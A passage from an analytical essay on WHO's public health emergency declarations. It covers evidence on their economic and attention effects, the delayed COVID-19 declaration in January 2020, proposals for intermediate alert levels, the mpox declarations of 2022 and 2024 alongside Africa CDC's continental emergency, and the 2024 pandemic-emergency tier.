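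Researchers also disagree about which date to use. *Effect of the Universal Health Coverage Healthcare System on Stock Returns* chose 11 March because earlier work had found sharp falls after WHO's announcement. It notes that other researchers preferred the date of each country's first confirmed case because they thought no single day could capture the disease's effect. *The Impact of Sudden Public Health Events* studied insurance companies' shares using 153 dates of disease news between 2003 and 2018, and wrongly counted SARS as a declared emergency. It therefore cannot separate the effect of declarations from that of disease news in general.

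Outbreaks can cause serious economic harm without any declaration. *SARS to novel coronavirus* describes substantial economic effects from SARS and from MERS in South Korea, neither of which WHO declared an international emergency. Share prices can understate this harm. *Analyzing the varied impact of COVID-19 on stock markets* reviews a study of Taiwan, which found that SARS and other disasters significantly affected hotel sales but had only a mild effect on hotel companies' shares.

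Forecasts made early in an epidemic are a poor substitute for measured losses. *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Stock Price of Socially Responsible Enterprises* cites estimates from April 2020 that world output would shrink by 3% that year and trade by 32%. The trade figure was the pessimistic end of a range, and the actual fall was much smaller. Neither forecast isolated the economic effect of WHO's declaration.

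### Searches, headlines and fear

*Characteristics, Influence, Prevention, and Control Measures of the Mpox Infodemic*, a review of earlier research, cites a study that found worldwide Google searches for mpox rose by 42.85% after the July 2022 declaration. Another study in the review found two peaks in searches that summer, one after WHO said mpox could spread through sex and one after the declaration.

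It is hard to attribute searches to the declaration mainly because the epidemic peaked in August 2022, according to *Mpox and Lessons Learned in the Light of the Recent Outbreak*. Many people therefore had local cases to search for in the weeks after the declaration. The review also cites evidence that interest in most countries rose with the first local case and faded quickly.

Other studies give exact dates, which makes it easier to see what else was in the news. *Trends of Online Search of COVID-19 Related Terms in Cyprus* cites research on six English-speaking countries, *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19* covers eight countries, and *Exploring online search behavior for COVID-19 preventive measures* covers the Philippines. *Public Attention to Mpox in China During the Pandemic* identifies four months when mpox searches peaked in China.

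| Place and disease | When searches jumped or peaked | WHO declaration | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six English-speaking countries, COVID-19 | 31 January 2020 | The day before | Britain confirmed its first cases that day |
| Eight countries, COVID-19 | About 20 January 2020 | Ten days later | China said the virus was contagious; first US case |
| Philippines, COVID-19 | 30 January 2020, and higher on 12 March | Same day as the first peak | First local case on 30 January; Manila quarantine announced on 12 March |
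| China, mpox | May 2022, July 2023, August 2024, February 2025 | July 2022 and August 2024 | New domestic cases in July 2023 |

The six-country result is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks, because interest had already jumped ten days earlier. The mpox peaks in China are more informative because WHO declared two emergencies in that period and only the second fell in a peak month. People seem to pay most attention when a disease comes near them, although a declaration probably increases interest for a few days.

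Newspaper coverage followed much the same pattern during swine flu. *Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany* found that the number of articles rose and fell almost exactly with the number of cases. The first articles appeared on 27 April 2009, two days after WHO's declaration and before the study's first German cases, but the outbreak in Mexico was also in the news that week. A Canadian study cited in *Risk Communication in the Alert Phase of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that coverage peaked when the virus arrived and again when vaccination began.

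Searches for mpox show interest but not necessarily fear, since someone may simply want to know where to get a vaccine. *Trends in Media Coverage During the Monkeypox Outbreak* comes closer to measuring fear, because it classified Japanese reports by whether they stressed the threat or ways of coping with it. Threatening messages were common, and far more frequent than coping advice, in both May and June 2022. The coverage was therefore already alarming before WHO declared the emergency in late July.

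Stigma is even harder to measure. The 2022 mpox epidemic disproportionately affected men who have sex with men, so more publicity could have helped them find care while also encouraging others to blame them. Online search totals do not separate these effects, and a declaration is only one of several possible causes of either.

The same data show little about whether repeated alarms cause fatigue, where people stop listening. Interest in mpox faded quickly, but interest in most news does, so this need not mean that people had tired of declarations. Even polio, which has been a declared emergency since 2014, is a poor test, because its unchanged status cannot explain why attention or donations rose in one year and fell in another. The nearly $3 billion pledged for Ebola in 2026 is some evidence that the world had not stopped responding, though most of it came after thousands of deaths.

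### Symbol or trigger

*Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)* takes the conventional view that a declaration draws attention and leads governments, media and the public to respond. Researchers at the London School of Economics treated this as an open question and set out to learn whether declarations release emergency funds or prompt action within countries, and whether rich and poor countries respond differently.

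A sceptic can reasonably call the label mostly symbolic. It obliges nobody to provide funding, and ministers often act because of what is happening in their own country. In May 2026, for example, Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. Tedros thanked President Museveni for this three days after the declaration, but Uganda already had two confirmed cases in its capital, which were reason enough to postpone.

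The argument that an emergency declaration affects funding and government decisions depends on institutions that have agreed in advance to act on an official announcement, as governments with vaccine contracts had in 2009. A declaration can also give a health minister an argument to use with a finance minister, though studies would have difficulty detecting this effect. It probably matters most early in an outbreak, when case counts are still too low to be persuasive.

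On the available evidence, a declaration seems to have a modest effect by itself and a larger one when a contract or fund is tied to it. Several people have therefore proposed tying more money to declarations. *From PHEIC to PHECs* suggests that Africa CDC's own declarations should immediately release funds from institutions such as the African Development Bank once a designated African leader has endorsed them.

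Automatic funding would bring help sooner, but it would also give governments short of money a reason to press for a declaration and donors a reason to resist one. WHO's decisions could then attract suspicion, as they did over swine flu. A fund could reduce the problem by releasing a small sum at the first credible report, as WHO's reserve did on 15 May, and larger sums as the outbreak grew, so that less money would depend on a single decision.

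## 2020–2021: COVID-19 and the dispute over a yes-or-no alarm

On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, and on 5 January it alerted all governments. By 16 January, Thailand and Japan had each reported a case. On 20 January, Chinese experts said on national television that the new coronavirus was passing from person to person. This chronology comes from *COVID-19* (2021), an outside review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which was co-chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January.

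### From 22 to 30 January

The members met by teleconference on 22 January but could not agree after four and a half hours of discussion. According to Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020), Tedros called the discussion "excellent" but said he needed more information. China had just announced new measures to contain the virus in Wuhan, and he asked the members to meet again the next day to consider them.

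Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January. That day Chinese officials told the committee that there were 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and that chains of infection in Wuhan were already four links long. An early estimate suggested that each infected person passed the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others. Any figure above one means an outbreak will grow unless something slows it.

Half the members wanted a declaration, according to the committee's chair, Didier Houssin, quoted in Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). The others thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China and the Chinese authorities seemed to be doing the right things. The committee still advised against a declaration. Several members hesitated because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of an emergency declaration, according to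 the meeting report (WHO, 2020), and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

"Too early" does not correspond to any part of the definition. The virus had already reached other countries, and the members expected it to reach more. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. But the members' complaint about the yes-or-no alarm suggests that some of them would have supported a milder warning if the Regulations had offered one.

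The committee had expected to meet again in about ten days, but Tedros went to China in the meantime and reconvened it after seven. By 30 January China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many as a week earlier, and 170 deaths. Nobody had died outside China. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) lists 83 cases in 18 other countries. Seven of those patients had never travelled to China, and the virus had spread between people in three of the countries. The Independent Panel counts 98 cases outside China.

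This time the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency the same day. The members advised against travel and trade restrictions and asked again about an intermediate alert, preferably one that WHO could create without renegotiating the Regulations.

They also wrote that governments should see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". Pielke reports that Clare Wenham, a global health researcher, and her colleagues suspected political pressure had affected the earlier meetings, writing that "it appears Member State representatives may have pushed against declaring" an emergency. This is hard to check without minutes. The change of mind also has an innocent explanation, since the new figures gave any undecided member a good reason to support a declaration.

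### Why the word "pandemic" got more attention

Six weeks later, on 11 March, Tedros said that COVID-19 could be "characterized as a pandemic". He added that the word did not change WHO's assessment of the threat or what countries should do (WHO, 2020). The Regulations did not use the word at that time, so the announcement had no legal effect. Many people took it as a formal step anyway. The World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus is officially a pandemic* (2020) reported that WHO had "officially declared" a pandemic.

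| Date | What WHO did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Accepted the advice not to declare an emergency | 557 in China, a few elsewhere |
| 30 January | Declared an emergency | 7,711 in China, 83 in 18 other countries |
| 4 February | Briefed governments | 20,471 in China, 176 in 24 other countries |
| 11 March | Called the outbreak a pandemic | More than 118,000 in 114 countries |

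Governments did far more after the March announcement than after the January one. Lundgren and colleagues counted 101 national states of emergency across 180 countries between January and mid-June 2020. Italy declared one on 31 January, the day after WHO's declaration, but very few governments followed it in February. Nearly all the others came between early March and early April.

Lundgren and colleagues warn that WHO's use of the word "pandemic" did not necessarily cause the rush of declarations. Cases outside China had multiplied 13-fold in the two weeks before 11 March, and deaths were rising quickly in Italy and Iran. Governments also seem to have copied their neighbours, which would produce a rush by itself. But on 11 March, 81 countries had no reported cases and another 57 had ten or fewer, so many of the governments that acted that month were not yet responding to a large outbreak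 at home. The word may well have been part of what alarmed them, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the news by timing alone.

If the March announcement did make a difference, it was probably because people already knew what "pandemic" meant. The Independent Panel found that many governments had not understood that the January declaration was the highest alarm WHO could raise. A health minister who wanted money from colleagues in February first had to explain an unfamiliar phrase. Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies director, was still annoyed about this two years later. "The warning in January was way more important than the announcement in March," he said, according to Channels TV's *Monkeypox*.

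A familiar word also has drawbacks, because most listeners will keep the meaning they already know even if officials define it carefully. Tedros warned that careless use of "pandemic" could cause needless fear or persuade people that the fight was already lost. In 2009 WHO had used the word correctly, by its own definition, for an influenza that was mild for most people, and the public felt misled.

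### The lost month

The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said the declaration had produced so little action because most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting to see what happened seemed less burdensome than acting on uncertain evidence.

Neither reason has much to do with the number of alert levels. All governments received the same warning on the same day, and some used it well. The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early fared much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to eliminate transmission rather than just slow it. The Panel attributes their success to experience of SARS in parts of Asia and to clear lines of authority. It chose the 28 partly because they had the best, worst and middling death rates,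 which makes it easy to credit the successful countries with good practices in hindsight. But it is hard to explain their different results by the alarm, which was the same for all.

Some organisations acted before the WHO declared an emergency. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit that funds vaccine research, was already sponsoring some of the first COVID-19 vaccine candidates on 20 January 2020, when there were fewer than 600 known cases worldwide.

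Clark thought countries' inaction mattered more than WHO's delay. Even if WHO had declared an emergency on 22 January, "we might still have ended up in the same place", she said in Daily Sabah's *World had chance to prevent COVID-19 disaster, expert panel says*. She also said the pandemic would not have happened without the delays in January and the lost month, "as simple as that". She was much more confident than the evidence allows, because nobody knows whether governments could have contained the virus in February, when most were testing only people who had recently been in Wuhan.

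The Independent Panel did not ask for an intermediate level. It wanted WHO to keep a single alarm and change how it used it:

- WHO should presume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise.
- It should base declarations on "clear, objective, and published criteria".
- It should tell countries what to do, and who should do it, on the day of the declaration.
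- It should be able to publish information about an outbreak without the government's permission, and to send investigators at short notice.

The first two proposals conflict a little, because objective criteria usually mean numbers and a precautionary official has to act before good numbers exist. WHO could reconcile them by writing the presumption into the criteria, so that a new respiratory virus found in two countries would count as an emergency unless someone could show why not. This rule would probably have produced a declaration on 22 January. It would also have produced one for MERS in 2013, so its drawback is that some alarms would last for years.

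The Panel also wanted an international fund that could pay out $50–100 billion at short notice "in the event of declaration of a pandemic", although it had pointed out that the Regulations did not define a pandemic. Such a fund would have repeated the arrangement of 2009, when large sums depended on WHO's use of a word that the Regulations did not mention.

### Proposals for more than two settings

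The committee's request for an intermediate alert started a wider discussion of how to replace or supplement a yes-or-no declaration. The smallest change would be to add one level below a PHEIC for events that were serious but did not yet justify the full alarm. A traffic-light scale would go further, requiring WHO to give every significant outbreak a colour and keep it up to date. Regional declarations would let WHO, or a body such as Africa CDC, raise an alarm for one part of the world. WHO could also keep the declaration as it is and publish its risk assessment for each outbreak more prominently.

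The model used earlier for precaution shows what an extra alarm level could achieve. If a false alarm does 6 units of harm and a timely declaration prevents 20, WHO should declare when the chance of a large outbreak is above 23%. If WHO also has an amber level that does 2 units of harm when the outbreak stays small and prevents 10 when it grows, it should go to amber above 17% and to the full alarm above 29%. The world gets some warning sooner, but the full alarm comes later than it would without amber.

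A middle "amber" level is useful only if it prevents more harm per unit of false-alarm harm than the full declaration does. If amber does 2 units of harm as a false alarm but prevents only 2 in a real emergency, WHO should never choose it, because the full declaration is better at any probability high enough to justify amber. These figures are invented, but the condition is general. Supporters of a middle level therefore need to show that governments would do something useful in response to it.

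### The review committee's answer

In November 2020 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to study additional ways of alerting the world. The matter went to a Review Committee of 21 experts, which was examining how the Regulations had worked during the pandemic. Lothar Wieler, head of Germany's public health institute, chaired the committee. Its members included Seif Al-Abri, whose government in Oman had gone against WHO's travel advice.

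Wieler was at first open to the idea. He told governments at the same Assembly that the relevance of an intermediate level needed to be "clearly examined", according to Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*. By March 2021 his committee had listed arguments on both sides, which he presented to WHO's members in *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR* (Wieler, 2021).

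Supporters argued that a middle level would prompt countries to prepare, let them match their response to the risk, and help release money in proportion to the danger. It might also encourage governments to report outbreaks sooner, because they would not expect the travel restrictions that a PHEIC can bring.

But nobody had settled who would decide the level or by what test. It was unclear what WHO would do at the middle level beyond what it already did through Disease Outbreak News, its public notices about individual outbreaks. An alert without specific measures would be of little use. The committee also saw a risk of "improper use", and feared that an outbreak confined to one region might get a reassuring label when it needed attention from the whole world. Arguing about levels could also distract governments from the larger problem that they were not following the advice they already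 had.

The committee decided against a new level. It instead recommended that WHO be "more assertive" in publishing its rapid risk assessments, according to Devex's *Could a mid alert system work for health emergencies*. WHO could do this through the existing notices or a new one called a World Alert and Response Notice (WARN), which would tell countries how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis. The committee also wanted WHO to explain better what a PHEIC means.

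A WARN looks much like an intermediate alert under another name. Its main advantage is that WHO could issue one as part of its ordinary work, without formally finding that an outbreak had met a threshold. This avoids much of the argument about thresholds but also makes the notice easier to ignore.

### WHO's earlier experience with a graded scale

WHO had already tried a graded scale, the influenza phases it used during swine flu and later abandoned. In April 2009 it moved from phase 3 to phase 4, and two days later to phase 5, as the evidence changed, which is how supporters of graded alerts would hope a scale would work. It then stayed at phase 5 for six weeks, although the virus was spreading across the world, and vaccine contracts depended on the move to phase 6.

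A cautious official might have waited just as long without the contracts. But the episode suggests that a graded scale doesn't remove the hard decision, because most of the consequences still follow from the top level, and people then argue about when to declare it.

The phases also measured only how far the virus had spread, whereas the January 2020 committee wanted an alert that reflected severity and impact. But severity often becomes clear only late in an outbreak. Early reports from Mexican hospitals in 2009 were frightening, and a severity scale based on them would have started near the top. Someone would then have had to lower the rating promptly, and WHO was slow to lower its existing alarms that year.

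### Which objections the evidence supports

The strongest objection to a middle level of alarm is that it would have no clear purpose. WHO issued a lower-level warning on 5 January 2020 and its highest alarm on 30 January, and most governments did little at home after either. They are unlikely to have ignored the highest level but responded to the one beneath it. The organisations that did act early, such as the vaccine funders, had decided beforehand what they would do and did not need a new signal.

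The evidence that a middle level would delay the full alarm is weaker. Swine flu is one example, and declaring amber on 22 January might have made it easier for the committee to postpone red. But COVID-19 cases multiplied so quickly that the members would probably have agreed on a PHEIC at their next meeting anyway. The risk of delay seems greater in slower outbreaks. The MERS committee could easily have left that virus on amber for two years. Amber might have been a fair description of MERS, but it would have been a poor one of the 2018–2019 Ebola outbreak, where the committee had already found reasons to refuse a PHEIC three times and amber would have given it a respectable way to refuse again.

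A middle level could also give governments something to bargain for, since an affected country that cannot prevent an alarm altogether may find it easier to argue for amber. Wenham and colleagues' suspicion that states pressed the committee in January 2020 makes this plausible, but it does not show that a graded scale would be worse. If states did press the committee, the yes-or-no system gave them eight days with no alarm, whereas amber would at least have been a warning.

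An amber alert probably would not spare countries from travel bans. Governments started closing their borders to West Africans the day after WHO's declaration in 2014, which suggests that the label matters. But in 2021 they banned travellers from southern Africa because of news about a variant, without any new declaration. Ministers looking for political cover for a ban could also cite an amber alert.

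A regional alarm would have matched the committee's view of Ebola in 2018, when it expected the disease to spread to neighbouring countries but no further. It would have been a mistake for COVID-19, which reached five of WHO's six regions within a month. Officials choosing between a regional and a global alarm have to predict how far a disease will spread, which nobody knows at the start.

When WHO's members added a level in 2024, they put it above the PHEIC, not below it, so the gap that the January committee complained about remains. Even without a lower level, the Regulations allowed Tedros to declare an emergency on 23 January with the support of only half his committee, because its advice does not bind him. No Director-General had yet acted without the committee's support, and he chose to wait for it.

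## 2022–2024: mpox, declared over a divided committee

In the summer of 2022 Tedros again had a divided committee, and this time he declared an emergency without its support. The disease was mpox, then usually called monkeypox, which causes fever and a painful rash and spreads mainly through close contact. Doctors in Africa had seen human cases since 1970, mostly in short chains of infection that began with an animal. In May 2022 mpox began appearing in countries that had never reported it, in patients with no connection to the places where it was common.

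### June 2022: advice against a declaration

The committee met on 23 June. By then 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases since the start of May, according to PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). Most patients were men who have sex with men, and one person with a weak immune system had died. Early research suggested that each patient infected 0.8 other people on average, but more than one among men who have sex with men. The outbreak could therefore keep growing in that group even if it died out elsewhere.

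The members decided by consensus to advise against a declaration, although a few disagreed. They agreed unanimously that the event was an emergency, found many aspects of it unusual, and thought the response needed international collaboration. As with Ebola in June 2019, it is hard to tell which part of the definition they thought the outbreak failed to meet.

They did name developments that should lead them to reconsider, including faster growth over the next 21 days, spread to more countries, cases among sex workers and more severe illness. WHO also described convening a committee as a way of raising the level of alert. This comes close to the intermediate alert that the COVID-19 committee had wanted, though it had no name or rules of its own.

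Gostin told Devex that he would rather the committee overreact than underreact, because he thought the world had only a short time to contain the virus. Some members had worried that a declaration would stigmatise men who have sex with men. A critic in Think Global Health replied that the outbreak spread further after the refusal, which made stigma more likely. However, nobody can show that a declaration in June would have slowed the spread.

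### July 2022: nine against, six in favour

The committee met again on 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members present. Cases had risen almost fivefold in four weeks, to 14,533 in 72 countries, and five people had died, all in Nigeria and the Central African Republic (WHO). Only two of the nine developments the members had agreed to watch had changed significantly. More countries had found their first cases, and case numbers had risen in parts of West and Central Africa. WHO still assessed the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe, as it had in June.

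This time the members could not agree. WHO published the reasons on each side.

| Issue | Members in favour of declaring | Members against |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | The outbreak met all three parts | No part named as unmet |
| Trend | Cases were rising and probably undercounted | No exponential growth in the 12 worst-affected countries, and early signs of decline in some |
| People at risk | Children and pregnant women had caught it, and it could reach other groups | Nearly all cases were among men with multiple male partners, so targeted measures could stop it |
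| Severity | Considerable illness | Low |
| Stigma | A problem to deal with, but no reason to hold back | A declaration could make it worse, especially where homosexuality is a crime |
| Usefulness | More attention, money and coordination, and fairer access to vaccines | WHO's warnings since May were already working, and needless alarm would increase demand for scarce vaccine |

Much of the case against declaring an emergency concerned the effects of doing so, which the definition does not mention. Some opponents also doubted that a declaration would help West and Central African countries build the laboratories and surveillance they lacked. These concerns are sensible, but the six members in favour had the stronger argument about the definition, since no opponent is recorded as disputing that the outbreak met it.

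### What Tedros decided

On Saturday 23 July, with more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, Tedros declared an emergency. At the press conference (WHO (2022)) he went through the five factors in Article 12:

- Information from countries showed that the virus had spread rapidly to many places that had not seen it before.
- The outbreak met the three parts of the definition. (The Regulations list the decision instrument here, but Tedros cited the definition instead.)
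- The committee had reached no consensus.
- The scientific evidence was insufficient and left "many unknowns".
- There was a clear risk of further international spread, but the risk of interference with international traffic was low for the moment.

The committee's advice and the science gave the Director-General no clear answer, so he relied mostly on how fast the outbreak was spreading and on the definition of an international health emergency. Like the Zika committee in 2016, he also treated the lack of knowledge as a reason to act, describing an outbreak spreading in new ways "about which we understand too little".

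Asked how the committee had divided, Tedros said that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one, compared with 11 and three in June. He would not call this a vote, saying that the members had gone round the table to see where most of them stood and that their role was to advise him, not to decide. He said that because the division was so close, he "had to act as a tie-breaker". Ryan, the emergencies director, denied that Tedros was going against the committee, saying it had not reached a view.

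Ryan was formally right, but nine to six is not a tie, and Tedros acknowledged that the opponents had a simple majority. The committee had reported a consensus in June despite three dissenters, but did not report one in July, when there were six. The Regulations do not specify how many dissenters prevent a consensus. Whether a Director-General has overruled his experts or decided without their advice can therefore depend on how the committee describes its disagreement.

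The recommendations issued with the declaration divided countries into four groups by situation. Tedros asked patients and their contacts not to travel, and otherwise advised against travel restrictions. He asked countries that could make vaccines, tests and treatments to produce more. About half the countries with cases had secured the main vaccine, and only about a million of the 16.4 million existing doses were in vials ready for use.

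### Was it a proper use of the power?

If the Director-General had to follow the committee's majority, the power to declare would in effect belong to experts he had picked. Governments elect him and can hold him to account for a decision he has explained in public.

Several lawyers also thought he had reached the right answer. Gostin told *Science* it was "crystal clear" that the outbreak met all the criteria (quoted in O'Neill Institute, 2022). A medical journal article summarised by the O'Neill Institute called the decision justified because most of the affected countries had never had the disease and the chance to control it was disappearing. The institute is a health-law centre at Georgetown University, where Gostin teaches, so these two opinions may not be independent.

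Critics were more concerned with how Tedros had decided. Wenham and Eccleston-Turner (2022), in *Monkeypox as a PHEIC*, noted that the committee existed to curb political discretion, and that Tedros had used his discretion as an elected official. According to *From PHEIC to PHECs*, they thought WHO was trying to reassert its authority after losing trust during COVID-19. Zinberg, a doctor, lawyer and former White House economic adviser, similarly complained that WHO was reacting to the last pandemic. If they are right, part of the motive for the declaration had little to do with mpox.

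Pielke made a broader criticism in 2020, before the mpox outbreak, arguing that WHO's way of taking expert advice had not kept pace with the rest of global health governance. When a committee mixes advice with political judgement behind closed doors, the public cannot tell whether an emergency declaration reflects the evidence or someone's view of what would be useful.

This criticism applies only partly to the mpox decision. Anyone could read the arguments on both sides, learn how many members held each view, and compare them with the Director-General's own reasons, which had not been possible for COVID-19. Advice and politics were still mixed, but mostly inside the committee, where doctors and scientists weighed stigma, vaccine demand and how governments were likely to behave. Heath doubted that experts had any special authority on such questions. Tedros weighed similar questions, but openly,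 and as the official whom the Regulations make responsible for the decision.

For that reason his decision looks like a proper use of the power, but the precedent is more worrying. A Director-General who can treat a nine-to-six majority as a tie faces few limits beyond having to publish the disagreement, and a later one might use the same freedom to refuse a declaration that an affected government did not want. However, a Director-General who went against a consensus, which Tedros did not, would find the decision much harder to defend.

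### What followed

On 20 October the same committee agreed by consensus that the emergency should continue, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). Members may be reluctant to end an emergency already under way, so this consensus does not prove that the nine were wrong in July. Tedros ended the emergency on 11 May 2023 (WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*).

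*The surge of mpox in African countries* (Gueye, 2025) reports close to 93,000 laboratory-confirmed cases in 116 countries, and 171 deaths, by December 2023. The course of the outbreak gave some support to both sides of the committee. Cases peaked in August 2022, only weeks after the declaration, and Spain had reported falling numbers before the declaration, although reporting delays may explain some of that fall. The members who opposed the declaration were therefore probably right that the outbreak was already slowing in some places. But more than 40 further countries found cases after the July meeting, as the members in favour had expected.

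African experts had a different complaint. In Scientific American's *'Their Lives Are Worth More Than Ours'*, published after the declaration, they argued that earlier action by WHO and Western countries could have helped control the disease in Africa. WHO added to the grievance by ending the emergency. According to *Mpox in Africa*, numbers were falling in Western countries at the time but rising in Africa.

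Within months a new strain, clade Ib, appeared in the mining town of Kamituga in the eastern DRC. The 2022 strain had been mild for most people. Clade Ib spread largely through heterosexual contact and was much more dangerous for children and during pregnancy, and close to half of infected pregnant women lost the baby, according to Katoto and Byamungu (2026), in *Sustaining Mpox Surveillance, Research, and Care Integration in a Post-PHEIC, Resource-Constrained World*.

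### August 2024: two declarations in two days

On 13 August 2024 Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security", its first such declaration. African Union countries had reported 17,541 cases and 517 deaths so far that year, and cases were up 160% on the same period of 2023.

The power came from a statute that African heads of state approved in July 2022, when they made the agency autonomous. Article 3 lets the agency declare a continental emergency in consultation with the affected countries, and coordinate the response to emergencies that either it or WHO has declared. The statute does not define a continental emergency or set criteria for one. A group of 20 experts advising Kaseya, the agency's head, supplied a definition and criteria in nine areas, including strain on health systems, economic effects and public fear.

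Africa CDC's advisers therefore both wrote the test and applied it, and the next group could write a different one. WHO's definition is at least fixed in a text that governments adopted, even if its committees have applied it inconsistently. But Africa CDC's advisers could openly consider matters such as economic harm, which WHO's committees have had to consider indirectly because the definition leaves them out.

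WHO's committee met on 14 August and advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day. He cited the new strain, its rapid spread in the eastern DRC and cases in neighbouring countries (*Public health round-up*). It is unclear whether Africa CDC's announcement influenced him. WHO must have arranged the meeting before the announcement, since it has to invite the affected countries to present their views. But members who knew that Africa CDC had already declared an emergency would have found it awkward to advise against one.

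### What the second declarer added

The continental declaration let African governments call for help without waiting for the WHO, and the African Union afterwards released some of its own money. Africa CDC also agreed with the European Union's health emergency agency and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic to distribute 200,000 vaccine doses. Twenty-eight partner agencies then worked under one plan and one budget, so the continental and WHO declarations did not lead to competing operations.

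The outbreak kept growing at first. By late September African countries had reported 35,525 cases and 996 deaths for the year, according to Ngongo, Ndembi and colleagues (2025), in *Unified continental approach to mpox preparedness and response*. But by late 2025 confirmed cases had fallen 60% from their peak early that year, and health workers in 16 countries had more than five million vaccine doses. Katoto and Byamungu credit these gains largely to African leadership. Nobody can separate the effect of Africa CDC's declaration from that of WHO's, because they came a day apart.

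### When the alarms disagree

During the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, some governments proposed letting WHO declare regional emergencies. A committee of experts asked them to consider what a regional declaration would do that a PHEIC did not, since WHO had already declared PHEICs over outbreaks that stayed mostly in one region. The committee also saw a risk of duplicating an alert system already under strain. The amendments did not include regional emergencies, but Africa CDC can declare its own, and the European Union gave itself a similar power in 2022.

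In February 2025 WHO's committee and Africa CDC's advisers met a day apart, and both unanimously recommended extending their emergencies, WHO's for three months and Africa CDC's for six (Ngongo, Gaye and colleagues, 2025, *Africa’s second plan to stop mpox outbreaks through intensification, integration, and legacy*). Tedros ended the international emergency on 5 September 2025 (WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*), and Africa CDC kept the continental one until 22 January 2026.

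For more than four months, mpox was an emergency for Africa but not for the world. The two decisions were consistent, because a disease can threaten one continent without threatening the rest. But if an African health minister cited Africa CDC's decision in asking for more money, a donor government that wanted to stop paying could cite WHO's.

The opposite case, in which Africa CDC declared an emergency and WHO refused, would be more serious. Other governments might respond with travel bans, and WHO would have no temporary recommendations in force advising against them. In 2024 WHO issued its recommendations six days after the continental declaration, too soon to test this. The two bodies also compete for leadership. Think Global Health's *Five Considerations for WHO Reform* (2026) described their responses to the current Ebola outbreak as a race.

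Katoto and Byamungu doubt that either the WHO or Africa CDC had good enough evidence to end its mpox emergency. Both cited a sustained fall in reported cases, but surveillance was also shrinking, partly because the United States had closed its aid agency, so some of the fall may reflect missed cases. In December 2025, a month before Africa CDC lifted its declaration, the new strain reached Madagascar. Still, they do not ask for a longer emergency. They want health ministries to treat mpox through the clinics that already handle HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and to pay for it from their ordinary budgets.

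## 2024–2026: the pandemic emergency tier and its first test

On 1 June 2024, ten weeks before the second mpox declaration, the World Health Assembly adopted the largest revision of the International Health Regulations since 2005. Governments had submitted more than 300 proposals after COVID-19 and negotiated over them for about two years. The best-known change added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 was the first new event WHO had to apply it to.

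### What the amendments changed

Many of the other changes concern help for poorer countries and supervision of the rules. During an emergency of either level, WHO must now work to remove barriers that keep countries from getting vaccines, medicines and tests. Governments agreed on a mechanism to coordinate funding for outbreak preparedness but did not commit a specific sum. They also set up a committee of States Parties that can help countries carry out the Regulations but cannot punish them. Each country must name a national authority to oversee this work.

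The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States had rejected them that July, arguing that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, though the text gives it no such power. Italy also rejected them, and the four countries on the older timetable had until March 2026 to object. A pandemic emergency is therefore a legal category for the DRC but not for the United States. This difference matters less because neither version of the regulations obliges a country to follow WHO's recommendations.

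### The four extra conditions

A pandemic emergency must already be a PHEIC, and its cause must be a communicable disease. A chemical or radiological accident could still be a PHEIC but could never reach the higher tier. Under the amended Article 1, the event must also meet all four of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
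- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those countries to respond, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, including disruption to international traffic and trade, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and whole societies.

The Director-General does not have to wait for the damage to happen, because a high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions. The phrase "to and within" excludes a disease that reaches many countries only as a few imported cases. The second condition covers the same group of countries, so the collapse of one country's health system does not satisfy it. The fourth condition probably adds little, since an event that met the other three would almost always need the response it describes.

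The table applies the first three conditions to four earlier emergencies. The answers are judgements, and a committee might well have disagreed with some of them.

| Event | Wide spread to and within several countries | Health systems exceeded | Substantial disruption | Pandemic emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, June 2009 | Yes | Doubtful | Some | Probably not |
| Ebola, West Africa, August 2014 | In a group of neighbouring countries | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
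| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | High risk | High risk | High risk | Probably |
| Mpox, July 2022 | Yes | No | Little | No |

WHO did call swine flu a pandemic, under its old phases. Unlike those phases, the new test also covers the strain on hospitals, which answers one of the main complaints of 2010. The problem of early evidence remains, since Chan could reasonably have found a high risk on every condition in April 2009.

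The table may also make COVID-19 look like an easier case than it was. On 23 January 2020, half the committee thought it was too early to declare even a PHEIC, so those members were unlikely to have supported a higher alarm that day.

### What the higher tier triggers

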